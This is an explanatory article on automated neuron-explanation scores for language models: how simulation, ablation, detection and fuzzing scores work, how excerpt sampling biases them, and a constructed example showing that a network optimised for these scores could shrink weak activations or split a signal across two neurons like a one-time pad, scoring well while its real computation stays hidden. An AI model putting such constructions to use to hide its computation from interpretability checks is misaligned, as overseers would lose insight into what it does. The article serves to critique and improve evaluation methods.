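# Optimising neurons for language-model explanation scores

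## How a language model scores the explanation of a neuron

An explanation score measures how well a short text describes what one part of a neural network responds to. One language model writes the explanation after reading examples, and another uses it to predict how the part will behave on fresh examples. The score is higher when the predictions match the actual behaviour more closely. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, and variants of it are now a common way to grade the parts of language models that people hope to interpret. Computing the score takes no human judgement, so a researcher can also adjust a neuron, or a whole network, to raise it. This might produce a network whose parts people can understand, or it might only make the parts easy to describe on the texts used to compute the score.

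### Neurons, superposition and dictionaries

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every neuron in the network computes a number called its activation. A neuron would be easy to describe if it had large activations at French place names and activations near zero everywhere else. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they activate in several unrelated contexts.

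One hypothesis about the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) adopts this hypothesis from earlier work. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others and interfere with them. Superposition is useful only when each feature is rarely active, because overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time.

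If features lie along directions that cut across neurons, one can go looking for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers call the set a dictionary and each unit in it a latent. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ passes through two steps:

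$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}$$

The rows of $M$ are the dictionary's directions, $\mathbf{c}$ holds the activations of the latents, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity among the latents, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Neither term has anything to do with explanations, so any readability of the latents is a by-product of sparsity. The reconstruction also loses something. When Cunningham and colleagues put reconstructed activations in place of the real ones at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

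### From explanation to score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed the original procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They wanted to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. They used GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set out the steps. The explainer receives five excerpts of 64 tokens each, chosen because the neuron activates most strongly on them, together with the activation at every token. Negative activations count as zero, and the rest go onto a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10. From this the explainer writes a short description. The simulator then receives the description and new text, without any activations, and predicts a value between 0 and 10 for each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation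 between those predictions and the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that OpenAI's released code puts all tokens of all excerpts into one pool. For a pool of $N$ tokens the score is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,\hat a)}{\sigma\,\hat\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(a,\hat a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\mu)(\hat a_i-\hat\mu)$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the pool, and hats mark the same quantities for the simulated activations. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the simulated and real activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Doubling every simulated activation, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the score, so the simulator has to get the pattern of activations right but not their absolute size.

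Cunningham and colleagues report scores for the first five latents of one of their dictionaries. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than making no prediction. The highest-scoring explanation, at 0.57, lists the number 5, followed by weaker activations at personal names and some nouns, so it describes a polysemantic unit. Zhang and Wang object that if an explanation may list unrelated triggers, a high score shows that the unit's behaviour can be put into words, but not whether the unit represents a single concept.

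Most explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons scored low. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, with an explanation that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI, an explanation with that score accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

The simulation score never touches the subject model's output. Bills and colleagues had a second measure that does, the ablation score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, let the model carry on, and checked how far its predictions of the next token had moved. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula:

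$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x))]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is the model's output distributions on text $x$, one for each token. The outputs become $m(x, n=s(x))$ when neuron $n$ is set to its simulated values, and $m(x, n=\mu)$ when it is fixed at its mean activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over token positions, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. A simulation scores 1 if it leaves the outputs unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much on average as fixing the neuron at its mean.

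With this formula, the size of the simulated activations now matters, since a neuron running at twice its proper strength will distort the outputs. Activations also count according to their effect on the output, so a weak activation with a large effect weighs more than a strong one with none, whereas in the correlation only the size counts. But the formula replaces a single neuron while all the others keep their real values, so good ablation scores for two neurons do not guarantee a good result when both run on simulated values at once.

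Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues used the correlation for most of their work after finding it a reasonable substitute. They also checked whether an explanation could score well by passing information between two models in a form that means little to a person. Human raters tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores.

### Which text goes into the score

All of these numbers depend on which excerpts are used. The obvious choice is random-only scoring, which draws excerpts at random from ordinary text. It tests whether the explanation holds for the neuron's behaviour as a whole, but it needs a lot of text because neurons tend to fire rarely.

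Cunningham and colleagues tested each explanation on only 640 tokens. They recorded each latent on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, gave GPT-4 five of the twenty strongest fragments to explain, and gave the simulator another five strong fragments and five random ones. If a unit responds strongly to one token in 10,000, a purely random sample of 640 tokens would contain a strong response only about 6 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the correlation would rest on weak activations and noise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore mixed strong and random excerpts, a method called top-and-random scoring, though they granted that random text would be preferable if there were enough of it. Atkinson and Feucht mention another motive in the original work. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it does, and the researchers still wanted to know whether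 the method could work where one exists.

The choice of fragments affects the scores considerably. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their scoring on random fragments alone, the scores were much lower. Their latents still scored higher than the alternatives, such as single neurons and principal components, most clearly in the early layers.

Top-and-random scoring is biased towards explanations that are too broad. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) notes that the strong excerpts contain many places where a prediction can be too low, while the small random sample contains few where it can be too high. For example, the OpenAI team found a neuron that responds to phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop", and according to Zhang and Wang, the explanation "stop" scores highly for it. Only text with "stop" and no negation would expose the mistake,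 and random excerpts seldom include such text. The sampling also gives little weight to the neuron's many weak activations, called the low-activation tail.

Chen measured how much the mixture of excerpts itself contributes to the score. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's strongest excerpts first. A rule that uses neither the text nor the explanation, and predicts activity on just the first five excerpts, reached an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 sampled neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its result, and GPT-4 is very unlikely to have used the order of the list. Still, a simulator can get a respectable score by recognising roughly which excerpts fit the explanation, even if it is poor at predicting which tokens within them activate the neuron.

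### Detection and fuzzing

A simulator has to produce a value for every token, which takes a lot of compute now that dictionaries have millions of latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) proposed yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and an excerpt and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether those are the tokens on which the unit is active. A common overall score is balanced accuracy, which averages the rate of yes answers on active excerpts and the rate of no answers on inactive ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

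Scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each with Llama 70b, an open model, would cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheapest form and $18,700 when the model answers token by token. The two cheaper methods seem to agree with people about as well as simulation does. Across 81 latents that people had also scored, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

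Their case for yes-or-no answers is that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when it is active captures most of its variance. The argument applies less well to an ordinary neuron, because no penalty holds its weak activations at zero. Yes-or-no tests also measure almost nothing about activation strength. For each of 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang made a reversed version of the correct explanation that swapped high and middling activations but kept the same on-off pattern. Scoring by predicted magnitude ranked the correct explanation first for 67 of the 80 features, while the yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. Their own ranking test, in which the model orders excerpts with weak, middling and strong activations, did so for all 80.

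Detection can test weak activations as well as strong ones, because each excerpt takes so little compute to score. Paulo and colleagues drew ten active excerpts from each tenth of a latent's activation range. Explanations written from only the strongest examples were less accurate in the lower tenths, which a test on strong excerpts alone would have missed.

By 2026 researchers were using all these measures, with settings that differed from paper to paper. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses detection, with up to 50 active excerpts spread over the quartiles of activation, 50 inactive ones, and a harder set of inactive excerpts on which a similar latent fires. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write explanations and grade the other's. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) also use detection, but they compare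 the top-activating excerpts with random ones, so a "detection score" does not always include weakly activating excerpts. They found that such choices affect scores much more than the thing under study. For simulation scores on a small Pythia model, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. Detection was the most robust of the four measures they tried. A modest rise in an explanation score therefore means little unless the experimenter kept the same excerpts or repeated the draw.

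In fuzzing, a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher than language models that have read it. Neuronpedia, a public site that stores explanations and scores for latents, crops its active excerpts around the strongest token, which lands in the centre 91 per cent of the time. Chen tested the rule "answer yes if the centre token is marked" on stored runs for 500 latents. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. The site does not keep the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on the rebuilding and does almost as well, at 0.969. In the few cases where the centre rule was wrong, the language models rarely followed it, so there is no sign that they were using this shortcut.

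### What there is to optimise

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Chen's paper contains a small example. A scorer trained on centred excerpts lost 63 per cent of its score when tested on ordinary text. The same kind of scorer, trained without explanations, still reached 83 per cent of the first scorer's score on centred excerpts that neither had trained on. Much of what the scorer learned in order to raise its score was therefore how the excerpts were cropped.

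In that case, the scorer was optimised. The explanation can also be improved. OpenAI reports higher scores after asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanation to account for them. Neither method changes the neuron. If the neuron itself is optimised for the score, how much can go wrong depends on what the optimiser is allowed to change.

The mildest intervention is to optimise a direction in a fixed model. A neuron's activation is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, while a direction $\mathbf{v}$ gives a weighted sum of the coordinates, $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. An optimiser can adjust $\mathbf{v}$ until this sum is easy to explain, as Bills and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL. The subject model's computation doesn't change, so the worst outcome is an easily explained quantity that has little to do with how the model works.

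A dictionary fitted to a fixed model has many directions, which together must reconstruct the model's activations. This requirement ties the dictionary to the model only loosely. If the optimiser accepts worse reconstruction in exchange for more readable latents, whatever was hard to explain can end up in the reconstruction error, where no latent has to represent it.

If the subject model can also be changed, training it for a higher explanation score can alter what it computes. OpenAI found that models trained with different activation functions (the rules that turn a neuron's input into its activation) got better explanation scores. Such a gain could come from neurons with simpler functions. It could also come from a network whose strongest activations are easy to explain, while the rest of the computation runs through weak activations or through combinations of neurons that no single explanation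 describes. The simulation score alone cannot distinguish these cases, and top-and-random excerpts provide the least evidence where the two would differ.

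## A constructed neuron that scores well while its weak activations do the work

A neuron can have a high simulation score even when most of its effect is unexplained. This section shows how, using an invented neuron with round numbers. The results are calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

### One concept and a tail

The neuron responds to a concept that is easy to name, say French place names. At every token that belongs to the concept it has an activation of 10. It also has a low-activation tail, a small positive or negative contribution at every token, whether or not the concept is present. The tail has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and it is statistically independent of the concept. The activation is therefore

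$$a = Mc + t$$

where $c$ is 1 at concept tokens and 0 elsewhere, $M = 10$, and $t$ is the tail, with standard deviation $\tau = 0.5$.

Superposition would produce a tail like this. When unrelated features overlap with a neuron, each causes weak activations in it, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that many such overlaps should add up to a roughly normal distribution. The tail is noise to anyone interested in French place names, but it may carry information about the other features, and the construction assumes that later layers use it.

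The tail would barely affect the explanation, because nearly all tail values become 0 or 1 on the explainer's scale from 0 to 10. The natural explanation is then "French place names". Real simulators do worse, but suppose this one follows the explanation perfectly, predicting 10 at every concept token and 0 everywhere else, so that $\hat a = Mc$.

If a fraction $p$ of the tokens belong to the concept, the simulated activations have variance $M^2p(1-p)$. Because the tail is independent of the concept, the real activations have variance $M^2p(1-p) + \tau^2$, and the covariance between the two is just $M^2p(1-p)$. Putting these into the correlation and squaring gives

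$$r^2 = \frac{M^2p(1-p)}{M^2p(1-p)+\tau^2}$$

The squared score is the share of the neuron's variance due to the concept. Chen derives an equivalent formula for a rule that predicts activity only at the centre token of each excerpt. Replacing centre tokens with concept tokens and squaring Chen's formula gives the formula above.

Suppose a top-and-random sample of 640 tokens has five strong excerpts that contain four place names each and five random excerpts that contain none. Here $p$ is 20/640, so the concept contributes a variance of about 3.03, while the tail contributes 0.25, which gives a score of 0.96. Four place names in 64 tokens may be generous, but with one in each strong excerpt the score would still be 0.87. Recognising the strong excerpts is not enough to reach 0.96, since a simulator that predicted one constant value throughout them and 0 in the others would score only 0.17.

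If one token in 10,000 of ordinary text is a French place name, the concept's variance drops to 0.01, while the tail's variance is still 0.25. The score falls to 0.20, and 96 per cent of the variance lies in the tail. The neuron, explanation and simulator are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of text.

A concept this rare could easily fill the strongest excerpts. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that the OpenAI team searched 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. That is about 3.8 million tokens, which would contain the concept about 380 times.

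Random-only scoring would approach 0.20 only with a lot of text. In a small sample with no place names, the simulator would predict 0 throughout and the correlation would be undefined. Cunningham and colleagues expected small random samples to underestimate the correlation for units whose strong activations are rare. A low random-only score on a real neuron could therefore result from a small sample or from the neuron itself. The constructed neuron's 0.20 is the value for unlimited text, so a larger sample would not raise it.

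Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how far top-and-random scoring, which takes half of its inputs from the strongest activations and half at random, favours explanations that are too broad. They widened correct explanations by labelling extra inputs at random until the concept covered twice as many as it should. A sound measure ought to give the broader explanation a lower score. Across their vision and language models, correlation gave it a lower score for 99.9 per cent of units when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60 per cent with top-and-random sampling. Most failures of this kind involved rare concepts.

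The constructed neuron behaves the same way. Doubling the labels lowers its score on ordinary text from 0.20 to 0.14, but the extra labels are so rare that a 640-token sample would usually contain none of them, and the score on that sample would stay at 0.96. This kind of check only tests whether a wrong explanation scores lower than the right one. "French place names" is already the right description of the strong activations, so a measure can pass the check and still give a high score to a neuron with an unexplained tail. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

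### The same neuron under ablation

To work out the ablation score of an invented neuron, one has to assume how the model's output responds when the neuron's activation changes. If an activation moves by a small amount $d$, the divergence between the old and new outputs is roughly $kd^2$ for some constant $k$. There is no term proportional to $d$ because the divergence is zero at $d = 0$ and can never be negative. Assume also that $k$ is the same at every token and that the simulation is calibrated, meaning that it is on the same scale as the real activations. The ablation score then becomes

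$$1-\frac{k\,\mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a)^2]}{k\,\mathbb{E}[(a-\mu)^2]} = 1-\frac{\tau^2}{M^2p(1-p)+\tau^2} = r^2$$

The neuron's ablation score is about 0.04 on ordinary text. Replacing the neuron with its simulation does nearly as much damage as fixing it at its mean, because both remove the weak activations. The score rises to 0.92 on the top-and-random sample, so ablation scoring doesn't protect against an unrepresentative choice of excerpts.

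The ablation score depends a good deal on the assumption about $k$. If the output is much more sensitive to this neuron at place names, so that $k$ is 25 times as large there as elsewhere, the score on ordinary text rises to about 0.5. If $k$ is 100 times as large, the score rises to 0.80. If no later layer uses the tail, replacing it changes nothing and the score is 1. The quadratic approximation is also doubtful for a jump as large as 10. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, so the approximation may overstate the effect of removing a spike, in which case the true ablation score would be lower than calculated.

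The correlation is the same in all these cases because it depends only on the activations. Relatedly, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) regard ablation or editing as critical for distinguishing the information a neuron encodes from the information the model uses.

### Shrinking the tail

An optimiser that can change the neuron can easily raise the neuron's score by dividing the tail by five, so that its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and leaving the spikes unchanged. Making the spikes five times larger would raise the score by the same amount, since only the ratio $M/\tau$ enters the formula.

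| Standard deviation of the tail | Score with 20 concept tokens in 640 | Score with one concept token in 10,000 | Tail's share of the variance in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.995 | 1% |

Shrinking the tail by a factor of five raises the score on ordinary text from 0.20 to 0.71, and shrinking it further raises the score almost to 1. The explanation is no better, and the tail carries the same information, because multiplying by five recovers every value exactly. Random-only scoring therefore reveals the tail in an ordinary neuron, but it is much weaker evidence about a neuron that someone has optimised for that score. Shrinking the tail raises the random-only score more than the top-and-random score, which was close to its maximum from the start.

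The information is useful only if a later layer can recover it. Multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by five restores the tail, but it also turns a spike of 10 into one of 50, which could badly disturb the output at every place name. A fixed linear weight on this neuron alone therefore can't give the rest of the network the same input as before.

A nonlinear function can. For example, the function

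$$g(a) = 5a - \tfrac{40}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$$

multiplies every activation below 1 by five, and still gives 10 when the activation is 10. A later layer needs a single ReLU neuron and a direct linear path to compute it. The tail comes out smaller at the concept tokens themselves, but those are only one token in 10,000.

The network could also use a second neuron to cancel the excess. Let $b = 10c$ be a neuron that responds to place names and has no tail. Then

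$$5a - 4b = 50c + 5t - 40c = 10c + 5t$$

and the original signal is back, with only linear weights. The helper neuron gets a perfect simulation score, so adding it raises the network's average score as well.

Another possibility is normalisation, in which a layer divides all the activations at a token by their overall size. Suppose every neuron's tail in the layer is five times smaller than before. At a token without spikes, the overall size is also five times smaller, so the division restores the tails. At a token with a spike, the spike makes up most of the overall size, so the division keeps the spike from growing. If other contributions dominate the overall size, the tails stay small even at tokens without spikes. Softmax linear units, an activation function that Anthropic researchers tried in 2022, are followed directly by a normalisation that could restore weak activations in this way.

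The ablation score also depends on how the later layer recovers the tail. With the nonlinear function $g$, the tail and the spike each have the same influence on the output as before the tail shrank. The ablation score on ordinary text therefore stays at about 0.04 while the simulation score climbs to 0.71. With the cancelling neuron, the ablation score rises to 0.50, because ablation fixes the first neuron at its mean but leaves the cancelling neuron running, which disrupts the cancellation at every place name. This makes the spike look more important than it was, and the tail less important.

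In practice, a tail can shrink only so far. Computers store activations with finite precision, and many neurons add their outputs to the same vector, so a tail of 0.01 might be lost where one of 0.1 would not. Training also often penalises large weights, which may limit how much the weights can compensate for a smaller tail.

A network could also raise its score by deleting the tail, which would actually make the neuron easier to understand. But if the tail helps to predict the next token, deleting it makes the predictions worse, whereas shrinking and restoring it need not. There is therefore some reason to expect a network trained for both prediction and explanation scores to shrink and restore the tail, though whether gradient descent would find this solution is an empirical question.

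Rank correlation is of little use as a replacement. It compares the order of the activations and ignores their size, so it does not change when the tail shrinks. On ordinary text, the perfect simulator would get a rank correlation of about 0.017 even if the tail were far too small to affect anything, because nearly all tokens lack the concept and the simulator gives them all the same value. Rank correlation failed both of the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues for a similar reason.

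Trained networks do contain signals that matter a lot but account for little of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of a binary input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. The network got both right on every held-out example. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. Even in the units that encoded the hard feature, the easy one tended to explain more of the activity.

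The results come from an earlier study by the same lead author, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). It defines the variance explained by a feature as the $R^2$ of a regression from the feature's value to the layer's activations. For a single neuron and a single concept, this is the squared score in the formula above. Both features had the same role once computed, since each fed directly into its own output. The gap came partly from the order of learning and narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first.

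That network shows that ordinary training can leave an important signal with a small share of the variance. It is not evidence that optimising for explainability shrinks tails, because nobody trained it to be explainable. It also makes recovery by cancellation more plausible, because its linear final layer correctly recovered the hard feature from units in which the easy feature was usually stronger. Presumably the layer's weights combined the units so that the easy feature mostly cancelled out.

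### A signal shared between two neurons

So far the tail has been inside one neuron, where a detailed enough explanation could in principle describe it. A signal that exists only in the combination of two neurons is harder to detect.

Let $x$ be +1 or −1 depending on some property of the text that holds half the time, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Let $t$ be $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ with equal probability, independently of $x$. A trained network could produce the sign of $t$ without drawing random numbers, by computing a complicated function of the earlier tokens that no short explanation would capture.

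Neuron A has the tail $t$, and neuron B has the tail $t \cdot x$. Each also has spikes of 10 for a nameable concept of its own. Neuron B's tail is an irregular sign too, because flipping an irregular sign according to $x$ leaves it just as irregular. Anyone who looks at either neuron alone learns nothing about $x$ from its tail. The sum is different:

$$|t + t\cdot x| = \begin{cases} 2\delta & \text{if } x = +1 \\ 0 & \text{if } x = -1 \end{cases}$$

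A later layer can compute this absolute value with two ReLU neurons, since $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. It can then recover $x$ at every token where neither neuron has a spike, which is nearly all of them.

This construction is a one-time pad, with $t$ as the key and $t \cdot x$ as the encrypted message. Lampinen and colleagues use a more elaborate case, homomorphic encryption, to show how much the visible patterns in a system can differ from what it computes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it.

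If $\delta$ is 0.1, each neuron scores 0.998 on the top-and-random sample and 0.71 on ordinary text, as in the table. A better explanation of either neuron wouldn't help. Suppose someone guesses that neuron B has to do with the past tense and adds this to its explanation. Because $t \cdot x$ and $x$ are uncorrelated, a simulator that used this information would gain nothing, and its score would probably fall. Checking whether the two neurons are correlated wouldn't help either, because their tails are uncorrelated when $x$ is balanced.

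Averaging the scores over a whole network doesn't solve the problem. The average for $n$ neurons is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(a_i,\hat a_i)$$

and each term depends only on how one neuron's activations relate to that neuron's own simulation. How the unexplained parts of different neurons relate to one another does not enter the formula at all. Imagine a second network in which neuron B's tail is a fresh irregular sign, unrelated to $t$ or $x$. Every neuron has the same score as before, so the average is the same. But the first network carries $x$ in this pair of neurons and the second does not. No threshold on the average could tell them apart, however high it was.

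Ablating either neuron exposes the problem. If a simulation replaces neuron A, its tail disappears and the later layer computes $|0 + t \cdot x| = \delta$, whatever the value of $x$. Replacing neuron B has the same result. If the model was using $x$, its output changes and the ablation score falls below 1. The lower score shows that the explanation is missing something, but not that the missing part is the past tense or that it takes two neurons to express it.

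Ablating one neuron at a time becomes less reliable if the network contains spare copies of $x$. Suppose ten pairs of neurons each carry $x$ in this way, with a different irregular sign for each pair, and a later layer averages the ten results. Replacing a single neuron then shifts the average by only a tenth as much as it would with one pair, so under the quadratic approximation it does a hundredth of the damage. The neuron's ablation score rises from 0.04 with one pair to 0.80 with ten. Replacing all twenty neurons at once removes $x$ completely and does about 200 times as much damage as replacing any one of them. Researchers have to run many neurons on simulated activations at the same time to detect this.

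The example shows that such a neuron is possible but doesn't show how common such neurons are. It assumes spikes of equal height. If the spikes varied with a standard deviation of 3 around a mean of 10, a simulator that predicted the same value for each would score at most about 0.96, even without a tail. Real neurons are also much less tidy. Lee and colleagues obtained an average score of only 0.12 for randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons, with explanations by GPT-4 and simulations by GPT-3.5. The assumption that weak activations account for much of a neuron's effect has better support. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, attribute only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect to its highest activations.

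## How much of a real neuron's effect lies outside its strongest activations

Weak activations made up 96 per cent of the constructed neuron's variance, and by assumption the network used them. Whether networks use the weak activations of real neurons has to be tested by experiment. The most direct measurements come from an image classifier, where most of a neuron's effect lies outside its strongest activations, although some of that effect may be noise. The evidence from language models is less direct.

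### Zeroing the channels of an image classifier

Oikarinen and Weng studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Its units are channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image to produce a map of activations. Oikarinen and Weng averaged this map to get the channel's activation on the image. They then set one channel at a time to zero and ran the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they recorded whether the network still classified it correctly and how the loss changed. The loss is higher when the network gives the right class a lower probability.

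The impact of channel $k$ on an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is

$$I_k(x,y) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}$$

Here $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy with the channel minus the accuracy without it, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy over all images. $\Delta L_k$ is the same difference for the loss. A positive impact means that the channel helps. To see where the impact falls, Oikarinen and Weng ordered the images from the strongest activation to the weakest and defined Top Impact as

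$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in S_\beta} |I_k(x,y)|}{\sum_{x \in S_1} |I_k(x,y)|}$$

where $S_\beta$ is the fraction $\beta$ of images with the strongest activations, so that $S_1$ is all of them. This is the share of the total absolute impact that falls on the top fraction $\beta$ of images. If every image mattered equally, it would be equal to $\beta$.

| Images with the strongest activations | Top Impact, first convolution | Top Impact, last block | Top Impact, all channels |
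|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.52% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Most of a neuron's impact falls outside its strongest activations, with 98.5 per cent outside the top 0.2 per cent of images and 69 per cent outside the top tenth. Strongly activating images have more impact individually, but there are few of them. An image in the top 0.2 per cent has about 7.6 times the average impact, and an image in the top tenth has about seven times as much as one in the bottom half. The impact is more concentrated in later layers, while in the first convolution the top tenth of images accounts for little more than a tenth of it.

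Common methods of explaining vision neurons cover only the first rows of this table. MILAN, which trains a network to describe neurons in words, uses the 15 images that activate each neuron most strongly. One version of CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to a list of concepts, uses the top 100.

One reason to discount these figures is the averaging over the map. In an early layer, a strong response to one small patch of the image barely changes the average, so the ranking may miss some of the strongest responses. This could explain part of the difference between early and late layers.

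Zeroing is also an unnatural intervention. A channel with an activation of 0.4 on every image would carry no information, but setting it to zero would disturb the later layers on every image, because they were trained with it at 0.4. Real channels seem to have a baseline of this kind. Oikarinen and Weng's printed explanations of channels in the last block include a constant of roughly 0.4 to 0.55 for every image, while the strongest activations of those channels lie between about 5 and 8.5. Zeroing removes this constant too, and the effect of removing it counts towards the impact of nearly every image.

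The absolute values are a bigger problem, because they count noise as impact. Suppose that, out of 100 images, a channel improves the prediction by 4 units on each of the ten with the strongest activations. On the other 90 it shifts the prediction by 1 unit, improving it on half of them and worsening it on the rest. The top tenth then has 40 of the 130 units, or 31 per cent, about the same as the measured share. Yet all of the channel's net benefit comes from those ten images. The small shifts could be interference from superposition. They would still matter to someone who wants to predict what the network does on a particular image, but much less to someone who wants to know which computations it depends on. Top Impact discards the signs, so it can't distinguish this channel from one whose weak activations consistently improve the prediction.

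### Explaining the whole range

An explanation can also cover effects outside a neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng show that neuron 140, a channel in the last block, responds to birds over most of its range, with different kinds of birds at different strengths, so the explanation "birds" covers its middling activations as well as its strongest ones. Neuron 136 is more like the constructed neuron. Its strongest activations are on images of snow and skiing, and its lower ones are on dog-like animals. The earlier methods they tested described only the snow.

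Their remedy is a linear explanation, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$. For neuron 136, the concepts with the largest weights include snowmobile, ski and sled. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method fits the weights to activations over the whole range. It then builds a short list of at most ten concepts, adding one only if it raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02. With SigLIP, the average explanation of a channel in the last block has between four and five concepts.

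Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by simulating activations on 10,000 randomly chosen images, which amounts to random-only scoring. They used a different SigLIP model as the simulator. The SigLIP version reached an average correlation of 0.38 in the last block, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. The ablation scores were only 0.073 for the SigLIP version and 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect. Even with the best of these explanations, replacing a channel with its simulation did about 93 per cent as much damage as fixing it at its mean. Because the baseline is the mean, the constant that inflates Top Impact doesn't affect this result.

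An ablation score of 0.073 sounds much worse than a correlation of 0.38, but the two are roughly consistent. Oikarinen and Weng replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the ablation score with the absolute change in the loss. The loss can go up or down, so for a small change in activation it moves in proportion to the change, where the divergence moves in proportion to the square. Suppose that the loss is equally sensitive at every image, that the simulation is calibrated, and that its errors have the same shape of distribution as the activations. The ablation score is then

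$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|a-\hat a|}{\mathbb{E}\,|a-\mu|} = 1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

For a correlation of 0.377, the formula gives 0.074, very close to the measured 0.073. For the version that uses human labels, the formula gives 0.044 and the measurement is 0.043. The fit is looser for the older methods (0.018 against 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect), and applying the formula to averages over many channels is only an approximation. Still, if the network were much more sensitive to these channels on the images that the explanations cover, the ablation scores should be well above the formula's values, and there is no clear sign of that for the linear explanations. The measure is also demanding, since by the formula an explanation would need a correlation of 0.87 to halve the damage.

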